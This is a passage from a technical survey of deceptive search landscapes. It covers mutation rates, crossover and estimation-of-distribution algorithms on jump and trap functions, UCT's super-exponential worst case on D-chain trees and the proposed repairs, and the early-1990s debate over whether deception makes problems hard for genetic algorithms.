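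Nobody knows k in advance, and Doerr and colleagues showed that if the mutation rate differs from the best rate by a constant factor, the algorithm is slower by a factor that grows exponentially with k. They proposed drawing a new rate for every child. The algorithm picks a whole number a between 1 and n/2, with probability proportional to a^−β for some β above 1, and flips each bit with probability a/n. This distribution is called heavy-tailed because large values are uncommon but not extremely rare. The table gives the average wait at the edge of the gap for 100 bits, with β = 1.5.

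| Gap | Rate 1/n | Rate k/n | Heavy-tailed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 262 million | 20 million | 66 million |
| 8 | 25,000 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9.3 trillion |

With the heavy tail, the algorithm is slightly slower at the narrowest gap and about 2,700 times faster at the widest. Doerr and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 2,000-fold for a gap of 8 at every length they tried between 20 and 150 bits. But for 100 bits, a fixed rate of 4% would do about as well as the heavy tail at all three widths, so the heavy tail beats a moderately raised rate only at gaps wider than these. Nine trillion evaluations is still too many for most purposes, and for any fixed k, the runtime remains of order n^k.

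Heavy-tailed mutation also helps in the worst case, because its largest rate, one half, produces a random string. With 20 bits, this happens in about one child in 63, so the algorithm needs at most about 66 million evaluations on average to optimize any function, including the trap.

Large mutations can also trap a search. Wegener describes an algorithm that doubles its mutation rate at every step, from 1/n up to about one half, and then starts over. On one constructed function this works far better than almost any fixed rate, because the search must first follow a path in small steps and then make a single jump of about log n bits. The algorithm fails on another function, called "path with a trap", where scores rise along a path to the optimum but a large region of second-best strings lies about log n bits from the path. With a rate of 1/n, the search follows the path to the end and almost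 certainly never reaches that region. The cycling algorithm regularly flips about log n bits, lands in the region, and can then leave only by jumping directly to the optimum.

Adjusting the rate during the run can also fail. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) compared several adaptive rules on a jump function with a gap of 2. All flipped fewer bits when progress stopped. This is sensible on a smooth slope, but at the edge of the gap, only flipping exactly two bits could help.

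### Crossover between different parents

Crossover can get across a gap much faster than mutation if the parents have their zeros in different places. Suppose two parents on the 100-bit function with k = 4 have reached the edge, so each has four zeros. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so where the parents differ, the child gets a one with probability 1/2. Where both have a zero, only mutation can produce a one, with probability 1/100.

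| Zeros in the same place | Positions where parents differ | Average number of children until the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 262 million |
| 3 | 2 | 10 million |
| 2 | 4 | 410,000 |
| 1 | 6 | 16,000 |
| 0 | 8 | 650 |

If the two parents' zeros were in random places, they would have no positions in common 85% of the time. But the strings in a population descend from one another, and those at the edge tend to have zeros in the same places. Most of the theory is about this problem. In 1999, Thomas Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover helps, and Wegener's account of it gives a runtime of order at most n² log n for any fixed gap. Their algorithm uses crossover with a probability of only 1/(n log n), far less often than practitioners do, so that mutation has time to spread the population along the edge.

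In 2016, Duc-Cuong Dang and colleagues proved the first improvement for a genetic algorithm with ordinary settings, a runtime of order at most n^(k−1) log n for fixed gaps of at least 3. This corresponds roughly to the second row of the table, since with even slight differences in the population, mutation has to flip only k−1 of the k bits.

Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, proved a much stronger result by changing how the algorithm picks parents. If it often chooses the two most distant strings in the population, the runtime is of order at most k × 4^k × n log n. Earlier proofs treated crossover as a threat to diversity and relied on mutation to create diversity. Here, mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings farther apart than any before, and crossover between them produces more pairs at the same distance. The population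 is then unlikely to lose all these pairs before mutation produces one even farther apart.

Leaving out the unknown constants, this bound is 680,000 for 100 bits and a gap of 4, not much below the million from n^(k−1). For a gap of 8, it is 350 million, compared with 10^14 from n^(k−1). Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the ordinary algorithm is that slow. The new algorithm also needs a population of order 4^k log n, which is hundreds of thousands of strings for a gap of 8.

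The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm does not need a diverse population. It makes several heavily mutated children of one parent, picks the best, and crosses it with the parent to undo the harmful bit flips. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) derives sharper bounds on the time it takes to escape from the edge of a jump function, with separate estimates for the mutation and crossover stages.

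Jump functions make crossover look somewhat better than it is. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that a successful crossover usually reduces diversity, because copies of the successful child take over the population. This does no harm on a jump function, since that child is the optimum and the run ends. On a landscape with several gaps in a row, the algorithm would have to rebuild its diversity after each crossing.

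### Sampling from frequencies

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms sample new strings from a probability distribution instead of producing them from parents. The simplest, the compact genetic algorithm, stores the probability of putting a one at each position. Each probability starts at one half. In each round, the algorithm draws two strings and compares their scores. Wherever the two differ, it moves the probability slightly towards the bit in the better string.

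The compact genetic algorithm can cross a gap while rarely sampling strings inside it. Suppose there are 100 bits and a gap of 4, and each bit's probability of being a one has reached 0.92. A sampled string has eight zeros on average, and about one sample in 4,200 has none. Only 4% of samples fall into the gap, where their poor scores would push the probabilities back. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm with eight zeros left would need 25,000 trillion children on average to flip them all at once. The compact genetic algorithm finds the optimum much sooner because the positions of its zeros vary from sample to sample.

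*A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) shows that these algorithms can cross fitness valleys "at no extra cost" if the gap grows no faster than the logarithm of the string length. When the gap grows faster, the sampling fails. With a gap of 20 in the same example, nearly half the samples already fall into the gap when the probabilities reach 0.8, and only one in 5 billion is the optimum. Strings with more zeros score better inside the gap, so the comparisons push the probabilities away from the optimum. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) proves that the runtime grows exponentially with the size of the gap.

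More recent work shows that the method can make mistakes even on easy functions. *Runtime Analysis of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on the LeadingOnes Benchmark* (2025) studies a function that counts the ones before the first zero. The compact algorithm draws only two samples per round, so it often moves probabilities in the wrong direction after getting them right. It still finds the optimum efficiently, but this is harder to prove than for algorithms that draw larger samples.

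### Preferring rare scores to good ones

Algorithms that use large mutations, crossover or sampling still favor high scores. Frequency fitness assignment drops that preference. In *Frequency Fitness Assignment*, Weise, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm a table that counts how often each score has occurred. Every round, the algorithm adds one to the counts for the parent's score and the child's score. The child then replaces the parent if its score has occurred no more often than the parent's, even if its score is worse. The algorithm separately stores the best string it has found.

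Suppose this algorithm reaches the string of all zeros on the 20-bit trap. That string scores 19, and the count for 19 goes up every round the algorithm stays there. Soon 19 has a higher count than 18, so the algorithm accepts a child with a single one, which scores 18, and later a child with two. It drifts back and forth between few ones and many until it finds the optimum by chance.

The method uses scores only to tell whether two strings score the same. If we replace each distinct score with its own new value, the algorithm visits the same strings in the same order, provided that it uses the same random numbers. Weise and colleagues proved this with a short induction over the rounds. Trap functions, jump functions and the easy function that counts ones all give each number of ones its own score, so the algorithm searches all three in the same way.

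In 3,333 runs on 32 bits, the invariant algorithm needed an average of 1,620 evaluations for both the easy function and the trap. The ordinary algorithm would need about 10^48 evaluations for the trap. Across bit lengths n, the measured averages fit n² ln n, but this growth rate is an experimental fit rather than a theorem like the invariance.

The ordinary algorithm needs only about 160 evaluations for the easy function on 32 bits, so giving up the preference for good scores makes the search ten times slower there. In the experiments, this factor grew roughly in proportion to n. The method also needs a problem with few distinct scores. If every candidate has a different score, as with the lengths of delivery rounds, all counts stay low and the search becomes almost a random walk. The method also does poorly on flat regions. On a function with a plateau before the optimum instead of a gap,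 the algorithm quickly starts to move away from the score that the plateau's points share, and so leaves the region it ought to search. It was slower on this function than the ordinary algorithm by a factor of about n.

On randomly generated satisfiability problems with 50 variables, the new algorithm needed 93,000 evaluations on average, against an estimated 3.6 billion for the ordinary one. Weise and colleagues add that specialised solvers from two decades earlier would still beat the new algorithm. In a second study under the same main title, Weise, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried hybrids, one of which alternates steps of the two algorithms. Alternating helps when nobody knows whether the scores can be trusted, because no more than half the evaluations go to the less suitable algorithm.

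### A trap for one algorithm and not for another

Frequency fitness assignment works on the trap because the optimum sits at the end of a row of distinct scores. Suppose we keep the slope but hide the top score at a random 20-bit string. That string probably has close to ten ones, and if it has exactly ten, an algorithm can't distinguish it from the 184,755 others with ten until it evaluates it. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* gives the best possible average for trap problems as (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations, the same as for a needle. This must refer to the version with a hidden optimum, because if the optimum always lay opposite the end of the slope, an algorithm could find it by climbing the slope and flipping every bit.

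Jump functions are at the other extreme. For gaps up to almost half the string length n, *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* cites a best possible runtime of order n / log n. On long strings, an algorithm designed for jump functions can therefore find the optimum in fewer evaluations than the string has bits. The scores contain enough information to do this, but an algorithm that moves only to higher-scoring strings discards it.

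In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026), language models designed the better algorithm. They proposed search algorithms and proved runtime bounds for them in Lean, a program that checks proofs, without running the algorithms against each other. Lehre wrote a new deceptive problem so that the models couldn't repeat a known solution. The task is to select as many points as possible on a ring without selecting any two adjacent points. The order of the points around the ring is hidden. A valid selection scores the number of selected points plus a large bonus, and an invalid one scores only the number of selected points.

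Nearly every random selection on a long ring is invalid, so the ordinary algorithm adds points until it has selected them all. It then has to drop at least half of them at once to reach a valid selection, and Lehre proved that its expected runtime is exponential. The models' algorithm tests points in pairs. A pair scores 2 if the points are neighbours and much more otherwise, so the algorithm can reconstruct the ring one point at a time and then select every second point. Its expected runtime is at most of order n². Most of its evaluations test selections that are useless as solutions but reveal the problem's structure.

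### How far the proofs reach

A single constructed function is enough to refute a general claim. The proof for the trap function shows that searching near good candidates can be far worse than random search, and it covers every string length, which no experiment could. It doesn't show how often similar functions occur in practice. Theorists choose these functions because their symmetry makes the mathematics manageable, and that symmetry also affects how hard the functions are to optimize.

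On a jump function, the only string beyond the gap is the optimum. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) studies gaps that end before the optimum. If a search on 100 bits is stuck with eight zeros and can cross the gap by flipping any four of them, it has 70 ways across instead of one, and the average wait drops from 262 million tries to under 4 million. Valleys in real problems may well have many ways across.

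The formulas can also be a poor guide at practical sizes. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) proves its upper bound for gaps of at most (ln n)/20 − 1, so even a gap of 2 requires strings of more than 10^26 bits. The algorithm very probably works on much shorter strings, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Upper bounds are often loose as well. For a standard algorithm on jump functions, one of Lehre's runs produced a machine-checked bound of order n^(k+2). The true runtime is of order n^k, so the bound is too high by a factor of n^2, or 10,000 when n = 100.

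The absence of local optima does not guarantee a fast search either. Droste, Jansen and Wegener, in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the (1+1) algorithm can take exponential time on a function even when every string except the optimum has a better neighbour. In examples of this kind, the scores rise steadily along a winding path to the optimum, but the path has exponentially many steps.

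## Proofs about tree search when the best leaf looks bad from the root

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm always finds the optimum of a trap function eventually, but this can take about n^n evaluations. UCT also finds the best line of play eventually in a finite tree with fixed rewards, but it can need more than 10^7,537 simulations in a simple tree with 65,536 leaves.

### What UCT guarantees

Regret is the total reward lost over all simulations by not always choosing the best leaf. For a single row of slot machines, the regret of the rule that UCT borrows grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, and for many kinds of payout no rule can do better by more than a constant factor. Kocsis and Szepesvári set out to extend this result to trees. In their main theorem, they proved that if UCT's bonus is multiplied by the depth of the tree, then after n simulations the average reward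 at the root is within order log(n)/n of the best possible, and the chance of picking the wrong move falls towards zero as a power of 1/n.

That power can be tiny. In the theorem it is (ρ/2) × (Δ/36)², where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best move and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. With Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, halving the bound on the chance of an error takes about 10^78,027 times as many simulations.

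The proof also has a gap. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) traced it to a lemma that requires certain random quantities to be independent. They aren't independent in a tree, because the rewards from a branch depend on the search's earlier choices there. Shah and colleagues add that the proof needs runs with unusually high regret to be exponentially rare, which is false even for the simpler problem of choosing among ordinary slot machines.

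For trees with fixed rewards, there is now a sound proof of logarithmic regret. *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of UCT that also accounts for the cost of each evaluation and becomes ordinary UCT when that cost is set to zero. The paper proves, with the main steps checked in Lean, that the regret after T evaluations is at most A log(T + 1) + B. The constants A and B depend on the tree, and the paper notes that they can grow severely with depth. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how long a search will take in a particular tree.

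### A chain of tempting exits

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree, now known as the D-chain, in which UCT takes extremely long to find the best leaf. At each position, the program can take an exit or continue along the path. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, where D is the depth of the tree, and each later exit gives 1/D less than the one before. Continuing to the end gives 1. With D = 5, the exits give 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the full path gives 1.

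This tree resembles a trap function. Each step towards the best leaf makes the nearby rewards worse, and the leaf next to the best one has the lowest reward in the tree. The rewards are deterministic, so noise can't explain UCT's difficulty.

UCT adds a bonus to each branch's average observed reward, and the total is meant to be an upper bound on the branch's value. For independent draws from one slot machine, the machine's true average rarely exceeds this total. But the value of a branch in a tree is the reward of its best leaf, while the observed average covers only the leaves visited so far. The bonus allows for unlucky draws from those leaves, but not for the possibility that the search has been visiting the wrong ones.

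If 10,000 simulations on a chain of depth 16 have all missed the prize, the first exit has paid 0.9375 every time and everything beyond it has paid at most 0.875. UCT keeps the upper bounds of the two moves at the root nearly equal, which leaves the exit with more than 8,000 visits and a bound of about 0.98. The bound for the path toward the prize is therefore also about 0.98, which is below the path's true value of 1, so UCT is slow to return to it.

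### Counting visits from the prize back to the root

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects a mistake in the original lower bound. Its proof starts just before the search first reaches the prize. To get there, the search must choose at every position to continue along the path rather than take the exit. Suppose it has visited one of these positions M times so far, continuing along the path m times and taking the exit e times. Everything the search has seen farther along pays at least 1/D less than this exit, so the path's bonus must exceed the exit's by at least 1/D.

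The calculation is easiest for a variant that Coquelin and Munos proposed to make UCT explore more. It replaces the logarithm in the bonus with a square root, so the condition becomes

√(√M / m) − √(√M / e) ≥ 1/D

The path's bonus must therefore be larger than the exit's, so the path has had fewer visits than the exit, which makes M at least 2m. Dropping the exit's bonus and rearranging also gives M ≥ (m/D²)². Each position on the path thus needs at least max(2m, (m/D²)²) visits, where m is the number of visits to the position one step deeper.

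At the last position before the prize, the count is 1, because the search tried the exit first. With D = 25, the count doubles at each of the next 20 steps toward the root, reaching 1,048,576 four steps below it. The squaring then dominates, and the counts rise to 2.8 million, 20 million, 1.05 billion and, at the root, 2.8 × 10^12. An exhaustive search would look at only 2^25 leaves, or about 34 million.

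For standard UCT, the same argument gives M ≥ 2m and M ≥ exp(m / (2D²)). The second bound is now exponential in m instead of quadratic, so M grows much faster once m is large enough for that bound to exceed 2m.

Orseau and Munos also adapted the proof to the selection rule of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero picks the branch with the highest value of

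X + C × P × √N / (n + 1)

As in UCT, X is the branch's average reward, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the branch. P is a neural network's prior probability for the move, and C is a constant. If both moves always have a prior of 1/2, the proof gives M ≥ 2m and M ≥ (m/(cD))², with c = C/2. The table shows the minimum number of simulations obtained by iterating these inequalities, with c = 2 for AlphaZero's rule.

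| Depth | Leaves | Square-root variant | Standard UCT | AlphaZero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 459 million | 465 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 10^7,537 | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 524,288 | over 10^(10^1,000) | 5 × 10^107 |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.8 × 10^12 | over 10^(10^1,000) | 10^2,114 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 5 × 10^111 | over 10^(10^1,000) | 10^46,807 |

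These figures differ from the published ones. Coquelin and Munos gave 10^156,837 for the square-root variant at depth 20, where the corrected recurrence gives 524,288. Each level divides the bound by D⁴, and each later squaring also squares that divisor, so the exponents should have added up as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. The original proof had 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. The corrected paper also contains arithmetic errors. Orseau and Munos's last revision, from May 2024, still gives 2^1,024 for the square-root variant at depth 25 and 2^2,048 for AlphaZero's rule at depth 20, but the paper's formulas yield 2^16 and 2^256. Those bounds are weaker than the ones in the table because the formulas simplify the recurrence. These errors don't affect the theorem that the bounds eventually grow at least doubly exponentially with depth.

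The chain is consistent with the logarithmic guarantee. Until UCT finds the prize, each simulation loses at least 1/D, and the constants A and B must be large enough to cover the total loss. Coquelin and Munos describe the regret as having a transitory phase followed by logarithmic growth, and on the chain the transitory phase is too long for any conceivable computer to complete.

The program's loss in reward is much smaller. At depth 25, a program that takes the first exit gets 0.96 instead of 1. If we halve the reward at every exit and leave the prize at 1, that program gets less than half of the available reward. The gaps between exits shrink to 1/(2D), and the same derivation shows that UCT still needs more than 10^100,000 simulations at depth 20.

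### Ways off the chain

The bounds depend on several conditions, and a real program can avoid some of them. The simplest condition is that the search keeps returning to lines it has already finished. Orseau and Munos note that in a deterministic game, a program can mark a finished line and never play it again. If each exit ends the game immediately, the program will run out of exits after D simulations and find the prize on the next one. To rule this out, they let the tree continue forever below each exit, so there is always another unfinished line with the same reward. Long games come close to this, since a program can rarely finish every line below a move that looks good.

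The bound for AlphaZero's rule depends heavily on the network's priors. If the network gives the right move a prior of P at every position, the guaranteed doubling becomes growth by a factor of about 1/P. With P = 0.9, the count grows only about sevenfold over 19 levels, and the squaring never starts. The bound then allows a quick success but doesn't guarantee one. A network that favors the exits makes the search harder. The proof also assumes that the averages reflect only the chain's rewards, so a network that recognized the value of positions on the path could also help the search succeed.

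The proof also assumes that the search tries the exit first at every new position. If it chose at random, it could skip the last k levels by guessing right k times in a row. On a chain of depth 30, guessing the last ten moves correctly would lower the bound for the square-root variant from 5 × 10^111 to 524,288. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and a search gets few attempts because it rarely reaches a new position on the path. Restarting the search with different random choices would give it more attempts.

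Programmers can also raise the exploration constant. If c is 20 instead of 2, the bound for AlphaZero's rule at depth 20 falls from 5 × 10^107 to 1.7 million. But at depth 30 it is still about 10^481, and the larger constant makes the program waste more visits on bad moves in ordinary positions. The extra factor of D in Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem is also not enough at depth 30, where the position two steps below the root already needs about 10^265 visits.

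These worst-case results explain little about UCT's successes. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) criticizes this whole line of work because exponential bounds don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. The chain does disprove the belief, which Coquelin and Munos attribute to the field, that UCT automatically adapts to a tree's smoothness. UCT adapts well when all leaves below a branch are alike, but it can fail badly when they differ.

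### Repairs that assume no smoothness

One fix is to make the bonus large enough to give a true upper bound. The average of a branch near the root takes longer to settle than that of a branch near the leaves, because every level below it must settle first. Coquelin and Munos therefore multiply the bonus by a factor that grows about 2.4-fold with each level of remaining depth. With high probability, the regret after n simulations is then at most of order (1 + √2)^D × √n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound rules out the towers of exponentials on the chain.

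The drawback is that the program barely searches selectively. At depth 20, the factor for the moves at the root is about 32 million. A move's bonus therefore exceeds the entire range of possible rewards until the move has had more than 10^16 visits, even though the tree has only a million leaves. Coquelin and Munos give the example of a tree in which one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones. Ordinary UCT favors the branch of ones almost at once, but the modified version tries both branches about equally often for an exponentially long time.

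Another repair, Flat-UCB, treats every leaf as a separate slot machine. A leaf's draws are independent, so the usual bonus is valid there. Each position higher up takes the largest bound among its children, so the search goes to the leaf with the highest bound in the tree. With high probability, the regret (the total lost reward) stays below a fixed limit, however long the search runs. For a D-chain of depth 20, Coquelin and Munos' formula limits the regret to about 3 billion with 95% probability. But the limit is proportional to the number of leaves, so Flat-UCB is a safe form of exhaustive search that gains nothing from good leaves lying close together.

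An older method, adaptive multistage sampling, avoids drifting averages by estimating each position's value recursively before passing it up the tree. According to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024), its error shrinks in proportion to H ln N / N, where H is the number of moves it looks ahead and N is the number of samples per position. The running time is of order (K × N)^H, where K is the number of possible moves at each position. With two possible moves, 100 samples per position and a lookahead of ten moves, that is about 10^23 operations, while H ln N / N is still 0.46.

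### Repairs that need to know the smoothness

To beat exhaustive search safely, a program needs some limit on how much the leaves below a position can differ. Coquelin and Munos's main proposal, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), requires the user to supply such a limit, δ, for each depth. At every depth, at least one position on an optimal path must have no leaf below it that falls short of the best reward by more than that depth's δ.

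BAST computes two upper bounds for each position and uses the lower one. The first is the largest bound among its children, as in Flat-UCB. The second is the position's own average plus the usual bonus plus δ. BAST becomes UCT with a slightly different bonus if δ is zero at every depth, and Flat-UCB if δ is infinite. The user chooses δ by estimating how smooth the tree is, and a smaller δ makes the search faster but riskier.

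The second bound lets BAST stop exploring a large branch after relatively few visits. Suppose the best leaf below some position is worse than the optimum by Δ, where Δ > δ. With high probability, BAST visits that position at most about 6 log(...) / (Δ − δ)² times, however many leaves lie below it. With Δ = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and a tree of depth 20, the limit is about 2,100 visits at 95% confidence, even if there are half a million leaves below the position.

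Coquelin and Munos tested this on a function over the interval from 0 to 1, which they divided into 2^17 leaves. The function has a broad hump with a height of 0.9 and a narrow peak with a height of 1 near the right edge. Each reward was randomly 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 was the function's height at that leaf. Over ten million simulations, UCT got stuck on the hump. Flat-UCB lost an average of 0.23 per simulation, while always choosing the top of the hump would have lost only 0.1. BAST beat both when δ matched the function's steepest slope, and did best when δ was somewhat smaller. When δ was too small, BAST also got stuck on the hump, and this can't be detected from the program's own averages.

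BAST can't help on the D-chain. The last exit has reward 0 and is right next to the best leaf, so δ has to be 1, the full range of the rewards, at every depth. The algorithm then can't rule out any branch early and behaves much like Flat-UCB. With a smaller δ, the smoothness assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer hold.

*X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar idea to continuous spaces. Its algorithm, hierarchical optimistic optimisation, divides the space into ever smaller regions, which form a binary tree. Each region's upper bound includes an allowance for how much the reward can vary inside it, and the allowance shrinks as the regions get smaller. If the function has finitely many highest points and the user knows how smoothly it falls away from them, the regret after n simulations grows roughly as √n, so quadrupling n roughly halves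 the average loss per simulation. This growth rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, even though the number of small regions grows exponentially with it.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the assumption as weaker than BAST's. The user still has to supply a measure of dissimilarity that limits how far rewards can drop, but it doesn't have to be an ordinary distance. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) explains that the algorithm is much like UCT but has proper confidence bounds, and that computing them requires the numerical values of two smoothness parameters. HCT, a later refinement, needs these values too.

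### Polynomial bonuses

Shah and colleagues repaired the convergence theorem by changing the bonus. With the best choice of parameters, their bonus is proportional to N^(1/4) / n^(1/2), where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the branch. The error of the average at the root then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulations, apart from any error in the leaf estimates. They note that DeepMind's successful programs use a bonus of a similar polynomial form, √N / n.

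Apart from its constant, this is the bonus of the square-root variant, which needs 5 × 10^111 simulations on a chain of depth 30, so deep, deceptive trees remain intractable. The theorem is true with the new bonus, and it is compatible with the lower bound because its constants depend on the tree. One of its parameters has to more than quadruple with each additional level. The constants that multiply the bonus also depend on the gap between the best and second-best moves, so a programmer would have to know that gap to set them.

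Several later papers extend the result. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) covers games with random events, which Shah and colleagues had left out. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses similar bonuses for programs that account for risk as well as average reward. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) replaces the average with a power mean, which gives high rewards more weight. This doesn't change the lower bound on the D-chain, because until the search finds the prize, even the highest reward beyond an exit is 1/D less than the reward at that exit.

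Depth is also a problem in continuous spaces. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the convergence rate has an exponent between 0 and 1/2 that depends on the depth of the tree. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations when the exponent is 1/2, and 1,024 times as many when it is 0.1.

### Planners that adapt without knowing the smoothness

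Other planners take a target accuracy ε and guarantee an upper bound on the number of samples they need to reach it. They usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by some γ below 1 for each step of delay. Discounting removes the worst of the chain's difficulty. With γ = 0.9, a reward 30 steps away counts for only 4% of its undiscounted value, so a planner can ignore it unless it needs high accuracy.

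A planner that samples every move equally needs about (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)) samples when there are unlimited possible random outcomes. This grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, but Grill, Valko and Munos (2016), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, point out that it is still fewer samples than UCT needs in the worst case. UCT keeps returning to whichever branch has the highest total, which can take it very deep into the wrong one. Their own planner, TrailBlazer, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every move at each decision, and drops a move once its upper bound falls below another move's lower bound. It computes precise estimates only where it still has to choose between moves.

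TrailBlazer's guarantee depends on κ, which measures how many moves per position remain nearly optimal as the search goes deeper. With two moves per position, κ lies between 1 and 2. If moves have deterministic outcomes but rewards are random, the number of samples is of order 1/ε raised to the larger of 2 and log κ / log(1/γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 when κ = 1 and about 3.8 million when κ = 2, before constants. TrailBlazer doesn't require κ as an input. It uses fewer samples on an easy tree, and otherwise roughly as many as a uniform search would.

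Another approach is to make the problem itself smoother. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) adds a reward for keeping the choice of moves random. The value of a position then changes smoothly with the values of its moves, instead of switching abruptly from following one move to following another. The paper's planner, SmoothCruiser, estimates a position's value to within ε using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the tree looks like. Grill and colleagues knew of no planner with a polynomial worst-case guarantee for the problem without the added reward. However, SmoothCruiser solves a slightly different problem. With K moves and a weight λ on randomness, the smoothed value of a single decision can be too high by up to λ log K, and these errors add up over later decisions. A smaller λ reduces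 the error but makes the problem less smooth, so the search needs more samples.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, start from Levin tree search, which ignores rewards. It visits positions in an order that depends on their depth and on how likely a given policy is to reach them. If the policy treats the two moves at each position as equally likely, the search reaches any leaf at depth D within 2^(D+1) − 1 visits, which is the size of the full tree. It therefore can't get stuck on the D-chain, but it also can't use hints it finds along the way.

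To use such hints, their new algorithm in effect starts a separate search at every position and divides its time among these searches according to weights. A promising position gets a larger share, but a misleading one can't take all the time if the others keep reasonable weights. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a tree of depth 100 with a single solution among its 2^100 leaves. The tree has 1,000 marked positions halfway down, and the solution lies below one of them. A search that first finds all the marks and then explores below each needs at most about 2 × 10^18 visits, compared with about 10^30 for a search that doesn't use the marks.

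They also proved a limit on how much hints can help any tree search. Suppose there are *q* marked positions, including the root, each at most *a* steps below another, and the solution is equally likely to be at any position within *a* steps below a mark. Every search method then needs at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) visits on average, even if it knows in advance where all the marks are. For 1,001 marks and *a* = 50, this is about 6 × 10^17 visits.

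## Experiments with evolutionary search on landscapes built to mislead it

The proofs about trap and jump functions mostly concern algorithms simpler than the genetic algorithms people use. To study algorithms with a full population and crossover, researchers have relied more on experiments with constructed landscapes. From about 1990, many of these experiments addressed a dispute over whether deception is what makes a problem hard for a genetic algorithm. Deception turned out to be one cause among several. Genetic algorithms solved some deceptive problems easily and failed on some problems with little or no deception.

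### The claim that only deceptive problems are challenging

Das and Whitley (1991) make the boldest claim about deception in the title of their paper, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. The subtitle, "Global Search by Solving Order-1 Hyperplanes", indicates their reasoning. An order-1 hyperplane is the set of strings that match a schema with one fixed bit, such as 1\*\*\*.

The usual definitions of deception come from Whitley's *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (1990). Schemata that fix the same positions compete, and the one with the highest average score wins. A problem contains deception if the winner at some set of positions has different values there from the winner at a larger set that includes those positions. It is fully deceptive if the winners at all the smaller sets point to the same wrong pattern, and consistently deceptive if they point to wrong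 patterns that may differ from one another.

If a problem contains no deception in this sense, the winning bit at each position must be the optimum's bit, because the largest set of positions is the whole string and its winner is the optimum. We can then find the optimum without a genetic algorithm by drawing random strings and choosing, at each position, the bit whose strings score higher on average. If the score is the number of ones in 20 bits, the averages are 10.5 for strings with a one at a given position and 9.5 for those with a zero, and about 170 random strings are enough to get all 20 bits right roughly 97% of the time.

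This makes the claim look almost like a theorem, but it still depends on the assumptions that a reasonable sample will reveal the averages and that a genetic algorithm will use them.

### Easy problems with deception and hard ones without it

*Deception Considered Harmful* (Grefenstette, 1992) objects to predicting a genetic algorithm's behavior from average fitness over all possible strings. After the first generation, the algorithm no longer works from those averages, because selection has already changed which strings are in the population.

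Selection can remove deception in one generation, before it does any harm. In one small example, strings that begin with 111 score 2, strings that begin with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. The first position is deceptive because strings that begin with 0 average 1, while strings that begin with 1 average only 0.5. In a large random population, one string in eight begins with 111 and half begin with 0. Selection in proportion to score immediately removes the strings that score 0. Every remaining string that begins with 1 then begins with 111, so the observed average for a leading 1 rises from 0.5 to 2. With selection alone, the share of strings that begin with 111 grows from 12.5% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% over five generations.

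The reverse case is just as easy to build. Raising the score of the all-ones string in the 20-bit trap function from 20 to 2^20, or about a million, and leaving every other score alone adds about 2 to the average score of the strings that begin with 1. These strings had trailed by a single point, so they now lead. For k fixed positions, the all-ones schema had trailed the all-zeros schema by about k points and gains about 2^k, so it now wins at every set of positions and the function is no longer deceptive by Whitley's definition.

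The search is no easier, though. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm only checks which of two scores is higher, so it makes the same moves as before and still needs about 10^26 evaluations. Comparing averages in a random sample doesn't work either, because ones have the higher average only if the sample contains the all-ones string, and each random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being that string.

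So deception is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem hard. These two functions were contrived to show this, but the experiments that changed researchers' minds used functions that should have been easy according to theory.

### The Tanese functions

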